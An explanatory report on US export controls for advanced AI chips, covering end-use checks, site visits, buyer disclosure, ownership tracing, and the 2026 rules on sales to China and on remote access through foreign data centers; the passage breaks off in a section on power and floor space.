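# Site visits and business disclosure as conditions for buying advanced AI chips

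## Why a seller's government wants to see where the chips go

A government can make the sale of advanced AI chips to a foreign buyer conditional on site visits, business disclosure or both. In a site visit, officials enter the building where the chips run. Disclosure covers who owns the buyer, what it wants the chips for and who its customers are. The United States has written the most detailed such rules, because American companies design most of the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses the exports and polices them.

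### The chips and the case for restricting them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, the best-known designer, first made them for gaming, but AI developers now also use them widely to train and run models (Our World in Data, 2026). An advanced AI chip is one powerful enough that a government controls its export. US regulations measure that power as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of each operation. A chip that does 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000.

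A single chip is of little use to a company that trains large models. Server makers mount GPUs on boards with ordinary processors, memory and network links, then stack the boards in racks. Nvidia's annual report describes a liquid-cooled Blackwell system that joins 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. A data center houses many such racks, powers and cools them, and connects them with cables so they can work on one task.

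Governments worry about what people do with the resulting models. BIS (2023) justified its controls by pointing to weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems, high-tech surveillance, and China's aim of using AI to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and weaponized disinformation. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks, lists a contract for a facial recognition server at Minzu University of China, a university for ethnic minorities. The stated project was a "smart classroom", but C4ADS considers the contract particularly worrying because the Chinese authorities have used facial recognition to repress minorities.

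A complete ban would have drawbacks. A member of Congress forwarded to BIS a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American goods that the 2022 rule kept off the market. BIS replied that it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage. The agency's November 2026 restrictions on data centers also exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

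Advanced AI chips are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and officials cannot tell from the hardware how a chip will be used. A GPU that ranks videos one month can help train a model for cyberattacks the next. A government that wants to allow sales but prevent dangerous uses therefore needs information about the buyer, both before the sale and after delivery.

### One shipment, from designer to user

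Four or five companies may stand between Nvidia and the person using a rented machine. Nvidia designs the chip, and a contract manufacturer, usually in Taiwan, makes it. Nvidia then sells to "direct customers", which include server makers, distributors and some large cloud companies. One direct customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2026 fiscal year. Indirect customers, which include other cloud companies, AI developers and public bodies, buy through the direct ones. Nvidia's invoice is therefore often made out to a server maker, whose records show which company will run the chips.

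The *Wall Street Journal* traced one shipment of Nvidia chips through a series of companies, the last of which was a Chinese AI company. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, the Silicon Valley server maker Aivres bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Nvidia and sold them, in 32 racks, to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat for around $100 million. The Chinese company Inspur, which has been on the US trade blacklist since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent.

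The US government can see the most at the start of such a chain, where it can demand records from American companies. If the export needs a license, the application also names the parties abroad. BIS distinguishes the purchaser, who makes the deal, from the ultimate consignee, who receives the goods, and from any intermediate consignee, who acts as an agent along the way. If the export needs no license, officials have to work from shipping records. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), BIS analysts looking for goods bound for Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023 went through millions of these records, mostly using manual searches and spreadsheets.

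Many servers never pass through an American port. A manufacturer can assemble them in Taiwan and ship them directly to Southeast Asia. American law still applies because the United States claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on its technology. For advanced chips, this claim now covers every destination in the world, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But US customs officers cannot inspect servers shipped this way.

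Chips sold through a distributor are harder for both governments to track. If a Malaysian distributor sells to another Malaysian company, the chips cross no border, so neither country's customs service gets a declaration. Under US regulations, this is an in-country transfer and may require a license, but BIS learns of the sale only if somebody reports it or an investigator finds it. C4ADS notes that the rules already require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, and that gaps remain in enforcement against intermediaries.

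Once the racks reach a data center, the host government has information that the US government lacks, including the import declaration and possibly the building permit and electricity contract. But it usually has little reason to record each chip's serial number or to care about a promise the operator made to a foreign agency. At that point, the US government depends on what the operator reports and what a visiting officer sees.

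The cloud customer is the hardest party to observe because remote access lets it use chips over a network without possessing them, and no goods move when that access starts or stops. The best evidence is in the operator's contracts, payments and account records. Even these may name only a subsidiary and not the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. BIS (2026) gave this as the reason for its November 2026 rule, which aims to stop companies from getting around limits on physical shipments by renting computing power in third countries. The rule also covers a change of customers after delivery. Morrison Foerster note that it binds whoever then has the chips, even a company that took no part in the original sale.

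PC Gamer describes the Indonesian chips as "ending up in the hands of" the Chinese company. That could mean the chips were delivered to the company or rented to it, and an inspector would need quite different evidence to establish each.

### Three facts that a check may try to establish

Officials who check a sale may want to know whether the buyer is who it says it is, whether the chips are still where the exporter sent them, and whether permitted people are using them for permitted purposes. People can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of all three.

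Suppose a Malaysian cloud company gets a license for 20 racks of 72 chips each, 1,440 chips in all. It has declared that it will keep the racks at one address in Johor and rent them to local hospitals. Each row of the table describes a different thing that could happen next.

| What happens | Buyer is genuine | Chips are where they should be | Users and purposes are permitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
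| The company moves five racks to its second building across town, where the same hospitals use them | Yes | No | Yes |
| All 20 racks stay in place, and the company rents half of them to a Chinese weapons developer | Yes | Yes | No |
| The company is a front for another Malaysian firm that wanted to keep its name off the application; the racks are in Johor and serve the hospitals | No | Yes | Yes |

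An inspector who counts the chips in Johor will notice the missing racks. In the other two cases, the inspector will count 1,440 chips and may conclude that nothing is wrong, although one of those cases is what the controls exist to prevent. Somebody has to check customer accounts to find the weapons developer, and company registers and bank records to find the hidden firm.

The cases of the missing racks and the weapons developer both involve diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a person, place or use that the license does not cover. The front company would lose its license too, though it looks harmless by comparison. BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the US export regulations that deals with licenses, treats a license obtained through a false statement as void from the day of issue.

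### Licenses, conditions and checks

An export license is a government's permission for a particular export. In the United States, it covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application, up to a stated quantity and value, and generally lasts four years. A license condition is a duty attached to the license, such as reporting the location of the chips or admitting inspectors. The exporter normally holds the license and is responsible for its conditions, except those that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) directs at someone else. The exporter must also tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them. Breaching a condition violates the export regulations, but BIS can revoke a license without notice even if there has been no breach.

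BIS also releases a foreign buyer from license conditions if the rules later change so that the same goods could be exported without a license. The general export regulations still apply to the chips, but any right of inspection that rests only on a license condition ends.

An end-use check is an official inquiry, usually with a visit, into whether a foreign buyer is genuine and uses an item as declared. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, says its purpose is to find out whether a party is "a reliable recipient of U.S. items". A BIS analyst first picks out a risky shipment or company and notifies the foreign government or the company. An officer then arranges the visit with the US embassy, goes to the site and collects evidence. After the visit, the analyst has five days to write up the result and propose a rating, which a supervisor approves or changes.

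A favorable rating means the buyer is complying with the license and the regulations. An unfavorable one means there are signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or because nobody could find the business. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023: 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Officers were unable to complete a check more than twice as often as they found signs of a violation.

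BIS does some of these checks before it decides on a license application and others after delivery. A pre-license check is meant to establish who the recipient is, whether it is reliable, and whether the application is accurate. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account in its decision. A post-shipment verification is meant to confirm that the item is where it should be and that the buyer is using it as declared. BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* explains that these verifications can also follow exports that needed no license. Before delivery there are no chips to count, so an officer can examine only the company, its premises and its plans. A post-shipment verification can examine the chips themselves, but only after the buyer has them.

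Export control officers, BIS agents stationed abroad, do much of this work. BIS lists eleven posts: two each in Beijing and Frankfurt, and one each in Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul and Helsinki. The officer in Singapore also covers Malaysia and Australia.

An end-use check can draw on disclosures, audits of records and site visits. A disclosure is a statement by the buyer or the seller, such as a list of owners or a description of the planned use. In an audit, officials compare documents with one another, while in a site visit they compare the documents with what is at the site. The company in Johor discloses that it has 1,440 chips at one address. An auditor can check that figure against invoices, delivery notes and electricity bills, often without leaving the office, and can review months of customer accounts. A visitor can discover that the address is an empty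 lot, which well-forged invoices would hide from an auditor. But a visitor sees the racks on only one day and cannot tell by looking at them who is logged in.

### US chip controls from October 2022 to November 2026

BIS released its first controls on advanced AI chips for China on October 7, 2022. It released a second round on October 17, 2023, most of which took effect on November 17, and clarified it on April 4, 2024, in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. On October 2, 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened an advance-approval program to foreign data centers. BIS issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* on December 5, 2024, and *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a worldwide licensing scheme known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, 2025. In April 2025 the Commerce Department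 began to require a license for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, according to the research group Epoch AI. On May 13, 2025, two days before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind and not enforce the rule, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On January 15, 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that Chinese-owned companies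 need a license wherever they are. On July 14, 2026, BIS eased exports to the United Arab Emirates (BIS, 2026). On November 19, 2026, the rule on remote access took effect and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

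## Deciding which buyers must accept checks

BIS's export control officers cannot visit every data center that runs American chips, so US officials have to decide which buyers to check. Since 2024, they have sorted buyers by type of business, number of chips wanted, country and ownership in four instruments: the validated end user program for data centers (October 2024), the rule on sales to China (January 2026), a draft rule that the Commerce Department withdrew (March 2026) and the rule on remote access (November 2026).

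Only some of these instruments would have caught the Indosat sale, whose chips reportedly ended up serving a Chinese AI company.

### Vetting a company once

Under the October 2024 validated end user program for data centers, an operator could ask BIS to review it in advance. If BIS approved, American exporters could ship listed chips to the operator under a general authorization, without a separate license for each shipment. In return, the operator had to meet physical security and cybersecurity standards, report to BIS and let officials review its sites.

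The size of the order did not matter, as long as the operator expected enough purchases to make the review worthwhile. That made the program attractive to large, reputable cloud companies, which were probably not the ones BIS most needed to inspect. It also offered nothing to buyers in countries where the chips needed no license, such as Indonesia in 2024, so Indosat would have had no reason to volunteer.

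The program has probably ended. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 revised it and set security obligations that were to apply from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). When BIS rescinded that rule in November 2026, it could have brought back the 2024 version. But the investment writer Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that BIS removed the data center framework from § 748.15 of the export regulations. BIS's own list of amended provisions includes part 748, which fits this account. Some doubt remains because Gayed does not distinguish the 2024 text from the 2025 additions.

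### Selling to China under conditions

The January 2026 rule applies to China, the main target of the controls. BIS considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,832, qualifies, but its Blackwell chips are too powerful.

Several of the conditions protect American customers. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), total shipments of a model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States. If American customers have received 400,000 H200s, Chinese customers can receive up to 200,000. The allowance depends on American demand for the same model, and that demand tends to fall when Nvidia releases a better one. The exporter must also show that its Chinese sales will not take factory capacity away from American orders.

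Other conditions concern the chips and their users. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the chips match the license application. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Under the Federal Register notice, the applicant must also list any remote users from China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, including users whose ultimate parent is in one of those places.

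The laboratory test is the only physical inspection among these conditions, and it happens before the chips reach the buyer. It can reveal that an exporter has shipped a more powerful chip than it declared, but not where the chip goes after delivery.

### More chips, more conditions

The draft of March 2026 would have covered nearly the whole world. Officials had written regulations under which companies would need permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The burden on the buyer would have grown with the size of the installation. The Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis, who saw a document describing the plan, gave these steps:

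| Chips in the installation | Conditions in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 1,000 | Possibly a license. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to use software that stops them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits by US export control officials as well |
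| 200,000 or more | Possibly investment in American AI data centers, or security guarantees, by the buyer's country |

In this account, buyers would have disclosed their business in the license application, which must state the buyer's identity and intended use, rather than in a separate step. Because even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license, many small buyers would have had to give BIS this information, but only very large ones would have had to expect a site visit.

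A good argument for such a scale is that training the largest models takes enormous clusters, so a government with few inspectors should send them where the most computing power is. But the steps were very far apart. Indosat's 2,300 chips cost about $43,000 each, and at that price an installation of 100,000 chips costs more than $4 billion. If visits began only above that size, the Indosat sale would have required a promise from the Indonesian government but no inspection.

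A chip count also goes out of date as chips improve. A Blackwell chip has about two and a half times the TPP of an H100, the Nvidia model that preceded the H200, so 1,000 Blackwell chips can do the work of roughly 2,500 H100s. A buyer can also split an order among several companies. The anti-clustering software, which would have made it harder to combine many small installations into a large one, was presumably meant to address this.

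On March 13, 2026, eight days after the Reuters report, a government website showed that the Commerce Department had withdrawn the draft rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An administration official said any discussions of the proposal had been preliminary.

### The Saudi and Emirati agreements

When the draft became public, the Commerce Department said it wanted to formalize the approach of its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both countries had agreed to invest in the United States. Saudi Arabia also had to give government-to-government assurances before it could buy advanced chips, Alper and Nellis reported.

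A few more terms are public. In May 2025, the White House said that the Emirates would build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. It also said that the Emirates would bring their national security regulations closer to American ones, with protections against diversion. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would oversee.

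The announcement did not spell out those requirements, so an outsider cannot tell from it how often the companies must report, whether they must name their cloud customers, or whether American officials may enter the buildings. These details matter to anyone who wants to copy the agreements, because the investments provide no evidence about where the chips are or who is using them. The assurances could help establish both, since a host government has customs records and can order a company on its territory to cooperate. How much they help depends on what the government promised and whether it keeps its word.

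### Five countries and an exemption for American companies

The rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a license to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS justified the choice by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also restores an older license requirement for countries that the United States restricts because of national security (Country Group D:1), missile technology (D:4) or arms embargoes (D:5).

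This requirement has no minimum number of chips, and it would have covered the Indosat sale. Officials would have received an application before the racks left for Indonesia and could have asked whom Indosat planned to serve.

The choice of countries has drawn criticism. BIS did not explain its evidence for each country or show that new licenses would work better than enforcing the existing rules, according to *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). The criticism is partly fair, though known cases make it unsurprising that Southeast Asian countries are on the list. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, allegedly channeled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). Megaspeed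 denies wrongdoing. Neither the Megaspeed case nor the Indosat case explains why Brazil is on the list.

Any list of countries also gives smugglers a reason to move to a country that is not on it. BIS addresses this by letting the secretary of commerce add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Companies and individuals involved may be added to the Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to license requirements because they pose a risk.

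The prospect of such measures may already be affecting governments. Ang reported that Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centers more closely. Three days before the US rule became public, Malaysia had announced checks on whether imported chips had left the country again. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws.

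Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need the new license in the five countries. An American cloud company can therefore send chips to its own data center in Johor without one, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply. Morrison Foerster writes that the exemption depends on reports by whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly, and Gayed writes that the first reporting cycle starts on December 1, 2026.

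The exemption makes sense if the main worry is that chips will disappear, because US investigators can demand records from an American parent company and punish it at home. But an American operator can rent chips to a Chinese developer as easily as a Malaysian operator can, so the exemption covers only the five-country requirement. American operators must still follow the rule's separate limits on remote access.

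### Owners, renters and the 12,000,000 threshold

The license requirement for supplying Chinese-owned companies abroad dates from November 2023, according to Hogan Lovells (2026). It covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

Ownership is harder to check than an address, and a company can have Chinese shareholders without having a Chinese parent. Inspur owns one-third of the parent of Aivres, the server maker that supplied Indosat, but that stake might not make Inspur the ultimate parent. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to look beyond the ultimate parent, at any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in those countries. A minority stake may therefore call for more questions even if it does not by itself trigger a license requirement.

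Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent computing power without a license. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule reverses that position only in part, by regulating the supply of chips to data centers that rent out computing power. A supplier needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

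It takes 758 H100 chips to exceed the threshold. Each chip can do 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The total for 757 chips is 11,984,824, just under the threshold.

Nvidia's specification for its GB200 rack of 72 Blackwell chips lists 720,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. TPP excludes the shortcut, which leaves 360,000 trillion operations per second, or a TPP of 2,880,000 per rack and 40,000 per chip. At that rate, an operator could rent up to 300 chips to Chinese customers without a license, enough for four full racks but not five. If Indosat's 32 racks were of this type and all served Chinese customers, they would total more than seven times the threshold.

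BIS describes the threshold as a level of computing power that can be used to train or run advanced models. Smaller amounts can still be useful to a patient developer, because the threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not how long it can use them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but have slower connections between chips. A cluster of 757 H800s could do this in about five months. V3 is well behind the best models of late 2026, but it was one of the strongest openly available models when it was released.

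An operator might also try to stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. The rule therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two sites in different cities can count as one if a network links them in this way. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to work out whether BIS would combine them, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

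That leaves a possible gap for developers that rent chips at several sites. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s at each of three unconnected data centers. It has 2,100 chips, but no site exceeds the threshold. The arrangement would be poor for training one large model, which needs fast links between chips, but it would work well for answering users' questions or running many small experiments. An official would have to compare the three operators' customer lists to notice it.

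### The 90-day deadline

Some data centers were already supplying more than the threshold to Chinese companies when the rule came out. To continue, they must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, the end of a 90-day period that starts on November 19, 2026. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words.

The penalty is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand, but less so to one that already has all the chips it wants. BIS may have chosen this penalty because its authority over earlier deliveries is open to dispute. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". BIS had also been more lenient about chips already in place in its May 2026 guidance on sales to Chinese-owned companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). As Hogan Lovells explains, BIS told genuine data center operators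 that they could keep using chips they already had, even if the exporter had lacked a required license.

The deadline falls less than a month after public comments close on January 19, 2027. BIS could change the rule in response to comments, but operators have to apply before they know whether it will. The Asia-Pacific head of the data center company Digital Realty pointed out at an event in Singapore the day after the announcement that the rule was "still an interim rule", Ang reported.

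### Whether a license now brings a visit

BIS's summary of the November rule mentions due diligence, reporting and case-by-case review of applications, but not a site visit or audit that every licensed buyer must accept. In that respect the rule is less demanding than the 2024 program, which included on-site reviews among its conditions, and the March draft, which linked visits to size.

Case-by-case review lets officials make a visit or an audit a condition of a particular license. A Malaysian buyer with 500 chips might therefore get a stricter license than a Thai buyer with 5,000, if officials find its ownership more worrying. This flexibility lets inspectors concentrate on suspicious buyers, but buyers cannot tell from the rule what they will have to accept. Other governments also struggle to judge whether BIS treats their companies fairly, since individual licenses are usually confidential.

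### The dispute over worldwide licensing

The March draft failed, but the idea of requiring a license for chips everywhere has supporters. A smuggler could not avoid the requirement by setting up a company in an unlisted country, and officials would learn about each large buyer before delivery, when they could still refuse the sale. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Alper and Nellis that the draft could help the government deal with diversion to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure.

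Khan also made the main objection to the draft, that its license requirements were "overly broad". Khan said their global reach raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage in negotiations with allies more than it wanted security. The Biden administration had started from the premise that close allies should be exempt from most restrictions. Under the draft, a country like Japan or Germany might have had to offer investment in the United States to get 200,000 chips.

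The Commerce Department replied that it was committed to "secure exports of the American tech stack" and that its Middle Eastern agreements had already advanced exports. This does not really answer Khan. According to Reuters, the condition for the largest installations was investment or security guarantees. If a country could have met it with investment alone, the condition would have done nothing to prevent diversion. A worldwide rule that asked only for information, assurances and access would be easier to defend as a security measure. Allies could not accuse Washington of selling exemptions, though they might still object to American inspectors on their territory.

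Another objection is delay. BIS normally has 90 days to resolve a license application or refer it to the president, but Part 750 of the export regulations excludes time spent on a pre-license check or on obtaining government-to-government assurances. The checks and assurances that would make worldwide licensing informative could therefore hold up a sale indefinitely, while data center operators pay for land, power and construction. Sales can be delayed even after political approval. Three months after President Trump announced H200 sales to China, Alper and Nellis reported that national security requirements were still holding up shipments and might lead China not to buy.

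Advance approval, as in the 2024 program, is the usual remedy. The November rule goes further for American companies by letting them file monthly reports instead of obtaining licenses. If the 2024 program has ended, foreign companies with good records get no comparable treatment. That seems a mistake, because advance approval gave them a reason to accept inspections willingly.

The third concern is that buyers will turn to Chinese chips. Gayed argues that the AI Diffusion Rule drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. If such buyers leave, the United States loses sales and can no longer see what they are doing, since BIS cannot attach conditions to a Huawei chip. This risk depends on what Chinese manufacturers can deliver, because a buyer without a good alternative will probably accept site visits, however reluctantly. The type of condition also matters.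 An honest cloud company may tolerate disclosing its owners and admitting an inspector once a year, but a cap on its total number of chips would limit its growth however well it behaved.

The November rule is a compromise between these positions. It requires licenses for sales to countries that BIS distrusts and to Chinese customers anywhere, but not for most sales in allied countries. A Chinese front company in Portugal, for example, could still buy chips without a license application if it hid its ownership well enough. BIS would depend on the seller to notice.

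| Instrument | Trigger | Disclosure | Visit | Legal status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data center validated end user program, October 2024 | An operator in an eligible country volunteers for advance approval | Application and regular reports | On-site reviews | Probably ended by the November 2026 rule |
| Rule on sales to China, January 2026 | Sale to China or Macau of a chip below the performance limits | Supply certifications, customer screening and a list of certain remote users | Laboratory test of each shipment before export | In force since January 15, 2026 |
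| Draft on worldwide licensing, March 2026 | Nearly any export, with conditions that increase at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips | License application, with government assurances for larger installations | Possible for installations of up to 200,000 chips | Withdrawn on March 13, 2026 |
| Rule on remote access, November 2026 | Delivery to one of five added countries or to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, or more than 12,000,000 TPP for customers from Country Group D:5 or Macau | License application and due diligence on owners and customers; monthly reports for exempt American buyers in the five countries | No general requirement in BIS's summary, but BIS can add one to a license | In force since November 19, 2026; comments open until January 19, 2027 |

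## Testing what the buyer discloses

Before an officer visits, BIS knows only what the buyer and the seller have told it and what other records show. The simplest disclosure is an end-use statement, in which the buyer declares what it will do with the chips. A statement such as "AI services for hospitals" is easy to write and hard to disprove. A fuller disclosure is easier to test because its parts have to agree with each other and with records the buyer does not control, such as electricity contracts and customs declarations.

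### Who files what

The most detailed public list of questions comes from the 2024 validated end user program for data centers. The program has probably ended, but officials who review licenses case by case can still ask the same questions. BIS asked for the operator's structure, owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, every address where the chips would run, and any dealings with governments, armed forces or companies on the Entity List. The operator also had to name its current and potential customers unless there was "a legal prohibition or other such exceptional circumstances".

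Much of the rest concerned security, including guards, staff vetting, network design, activity logs and a plan to keep Chinese equipment out of the building. The operator also had to submit a "technology control plan" stating how much computing power each end use required. For example, an operator that planned to analyze hospital scans and run a chatbot had to give a figure for each, and an examiner could check whether the total matched the size of the order.

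The operator could apply itself, or an exporter could apply on its behalf. Either way, someone with authority to bind the operator had to sign a statement accepting the program's rules. After approval, the operator reported to BIS every six months. Companies that shipped chips to it from a third country also filed half-yearly reports, so BIS could compare the buyer's and seller's accounts of those sales.

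Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, the exporter submits almost all the information. BIS requires it to describe the buyer's physical security and know-your-customer checks, meaning the buyer's inquiries into its own customers' identity, ownership and purpose. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not give model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS authorizes it. The exporter knows little of this firsthand, so it has to pass on answers from a customer it wants to keep.

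| Information | Source | Who files it with BIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 application: owners, corporate ties, customers, security plans | Data center operator | Operator, exporter or reexporter |
| 2024 half-yearly report: chips in stock, delivery dates and recipients, use of computing power, current customers | Operator | Operator |
| 2024 half-yearly report: quantity, value and destination of chips shipped from third countries | Reexporter | Reexporter |
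| 2026 certification: customer screening and physical security | Mainly the buyer in China or Macau | Exporter |
| 2026 certification: intended remote users from eight listed places | Buyer or another party to the sale | Exporter |
| 2026 certification: chip performance | Independent US laboratory | Exporter |

The laboratory result is the only item in the table that comes from a party with no stake in the sale. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there. It may test a representative sample of each batch, and it chooses the sample itself. For the other certifications, BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" but does not specify its methods.

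BIS expected the January rule to add 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. Nobody could assemble a useful file on a Chinese cloud company in that time, though agencies often treat these estimates as a formality.

### What a business model shows

A buyer's business model describes who pays the buyer, what they pay for, and who funded the equipment. An end-use statement can be true without including any of this.

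The cloud company in Johor that wanted 1,440 chips to serve local hospitals would earn about $22 million a year if it charged $2.50 per chip per hour and customers used the chips 70% of the time. An examiner can ask which hospitals will pay that much, and whether their budgets include it. If the hospitals have signed for only $1 million, somebody else will probably have to pay, or most of the chips will sit idle.

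The business model also shows whom to investigate. A cloud company that owns its chips and rents them by the hour may have hundreds of customers. A company that leases its entire cluster to another cloud company has only one, and the people to investigate are that customer's customers. Some data centers rent out only space and electricity to tenants who own the chips. Their operators may truthfully say they don't know what the tenants are computing.

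The source of the money can be even more informative. Suppose a customer pays for three years of computing in advance, and the operator uses the money to buy the hardware. On paper the operator owns the chips, but the customer may have the right to choose their location, exclude other users and take them over if the operator fails. Prepayment is too common in the industry to prove anything by itself, but it gives the examiner a good reason to check the customer as carefully as the operator.

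### Tracing the owners

Checking ownership first makes sense because a Chinese ultimate parent can change the license requirement and the chance of approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises exporters to look for the ultimate beneficial owners of all their customers, wherever they operate. A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if the shares are in someone else's name.

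The examiner starts with the buyer's entry in the company register, lists the shareholders, and looks up each shareholder that is a company. The search continues until every chain of ownership ends in a person, a government or a company with widely held shares.

Multiplying ownership percentages along a chain of companies can obscure who controls the buyer. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60% of a Singaporean holding company, which owns 60% of a Malaysian buyer. The Shenzhen company has only a 36% economic interest in the buyer, but it can outvote the holding company's other shareholders, and the holding company can outvote the buyer's other shareholders. The Shenzhen company therefore controls the buyer and is probably its ultimate parent.

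Conversely, a buyer may be three-quarters Chinese-owned but have no Chinese parent, for example if three unrelated Chinese investors each own 25% of it. A search for the ultimate parent alone would miss this, but the wider inquiry that BIS has expected since November 2026 should catch it.

Screening software can miss a buyer's ties to restricted companies. Exporters can search the US government's Consolidated Screening List of restricted parties by name, but Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions*, a law firm's note on a September 2025 rule, warns that the list can omit companies in which a listed company owns 50% or more. BIS suspended that rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a truce with China, but a name search misses these companies whether or not the rule applies. Paul, Weiss add that BIS treats a listed company's large minority stake in the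 buyer, or a director shared with a listed company, as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before the sale.

All of this assumes that the registered owners are the real ones. A nominee owner holds shares for somebody else, often under a private agreement that no register records. An examiner may become suspicious if the sole shareholder of a company ordering $700 million of servers is a 26-year-old with no other assets, or directs 40 other companies from the same address. The examiner can get better evidence by asking who paid for the shares, who guaranteed the company's loans and who can sign for its bank account. Loan guarantees are useful because a bank that lends hundreds of millions of dollars usually wants a guarantee from somebody who has money, and a nominee may not have any.

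Access to ownership records varies by country. In 2022, the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that had opened registers of beneficial owners to the general public, so a company must now make a special request for some records it could once look up. BIS may have to ask the buyer for these records or seek help from the host government.

### Power and floor space

Chips need electricity, and a buyer can't easily exaggerate its supply. The January 2026 rule requires the exporter to tell BIS the chip's peak power consumption, which lets an examiner calculate the minimum supply the chips need.

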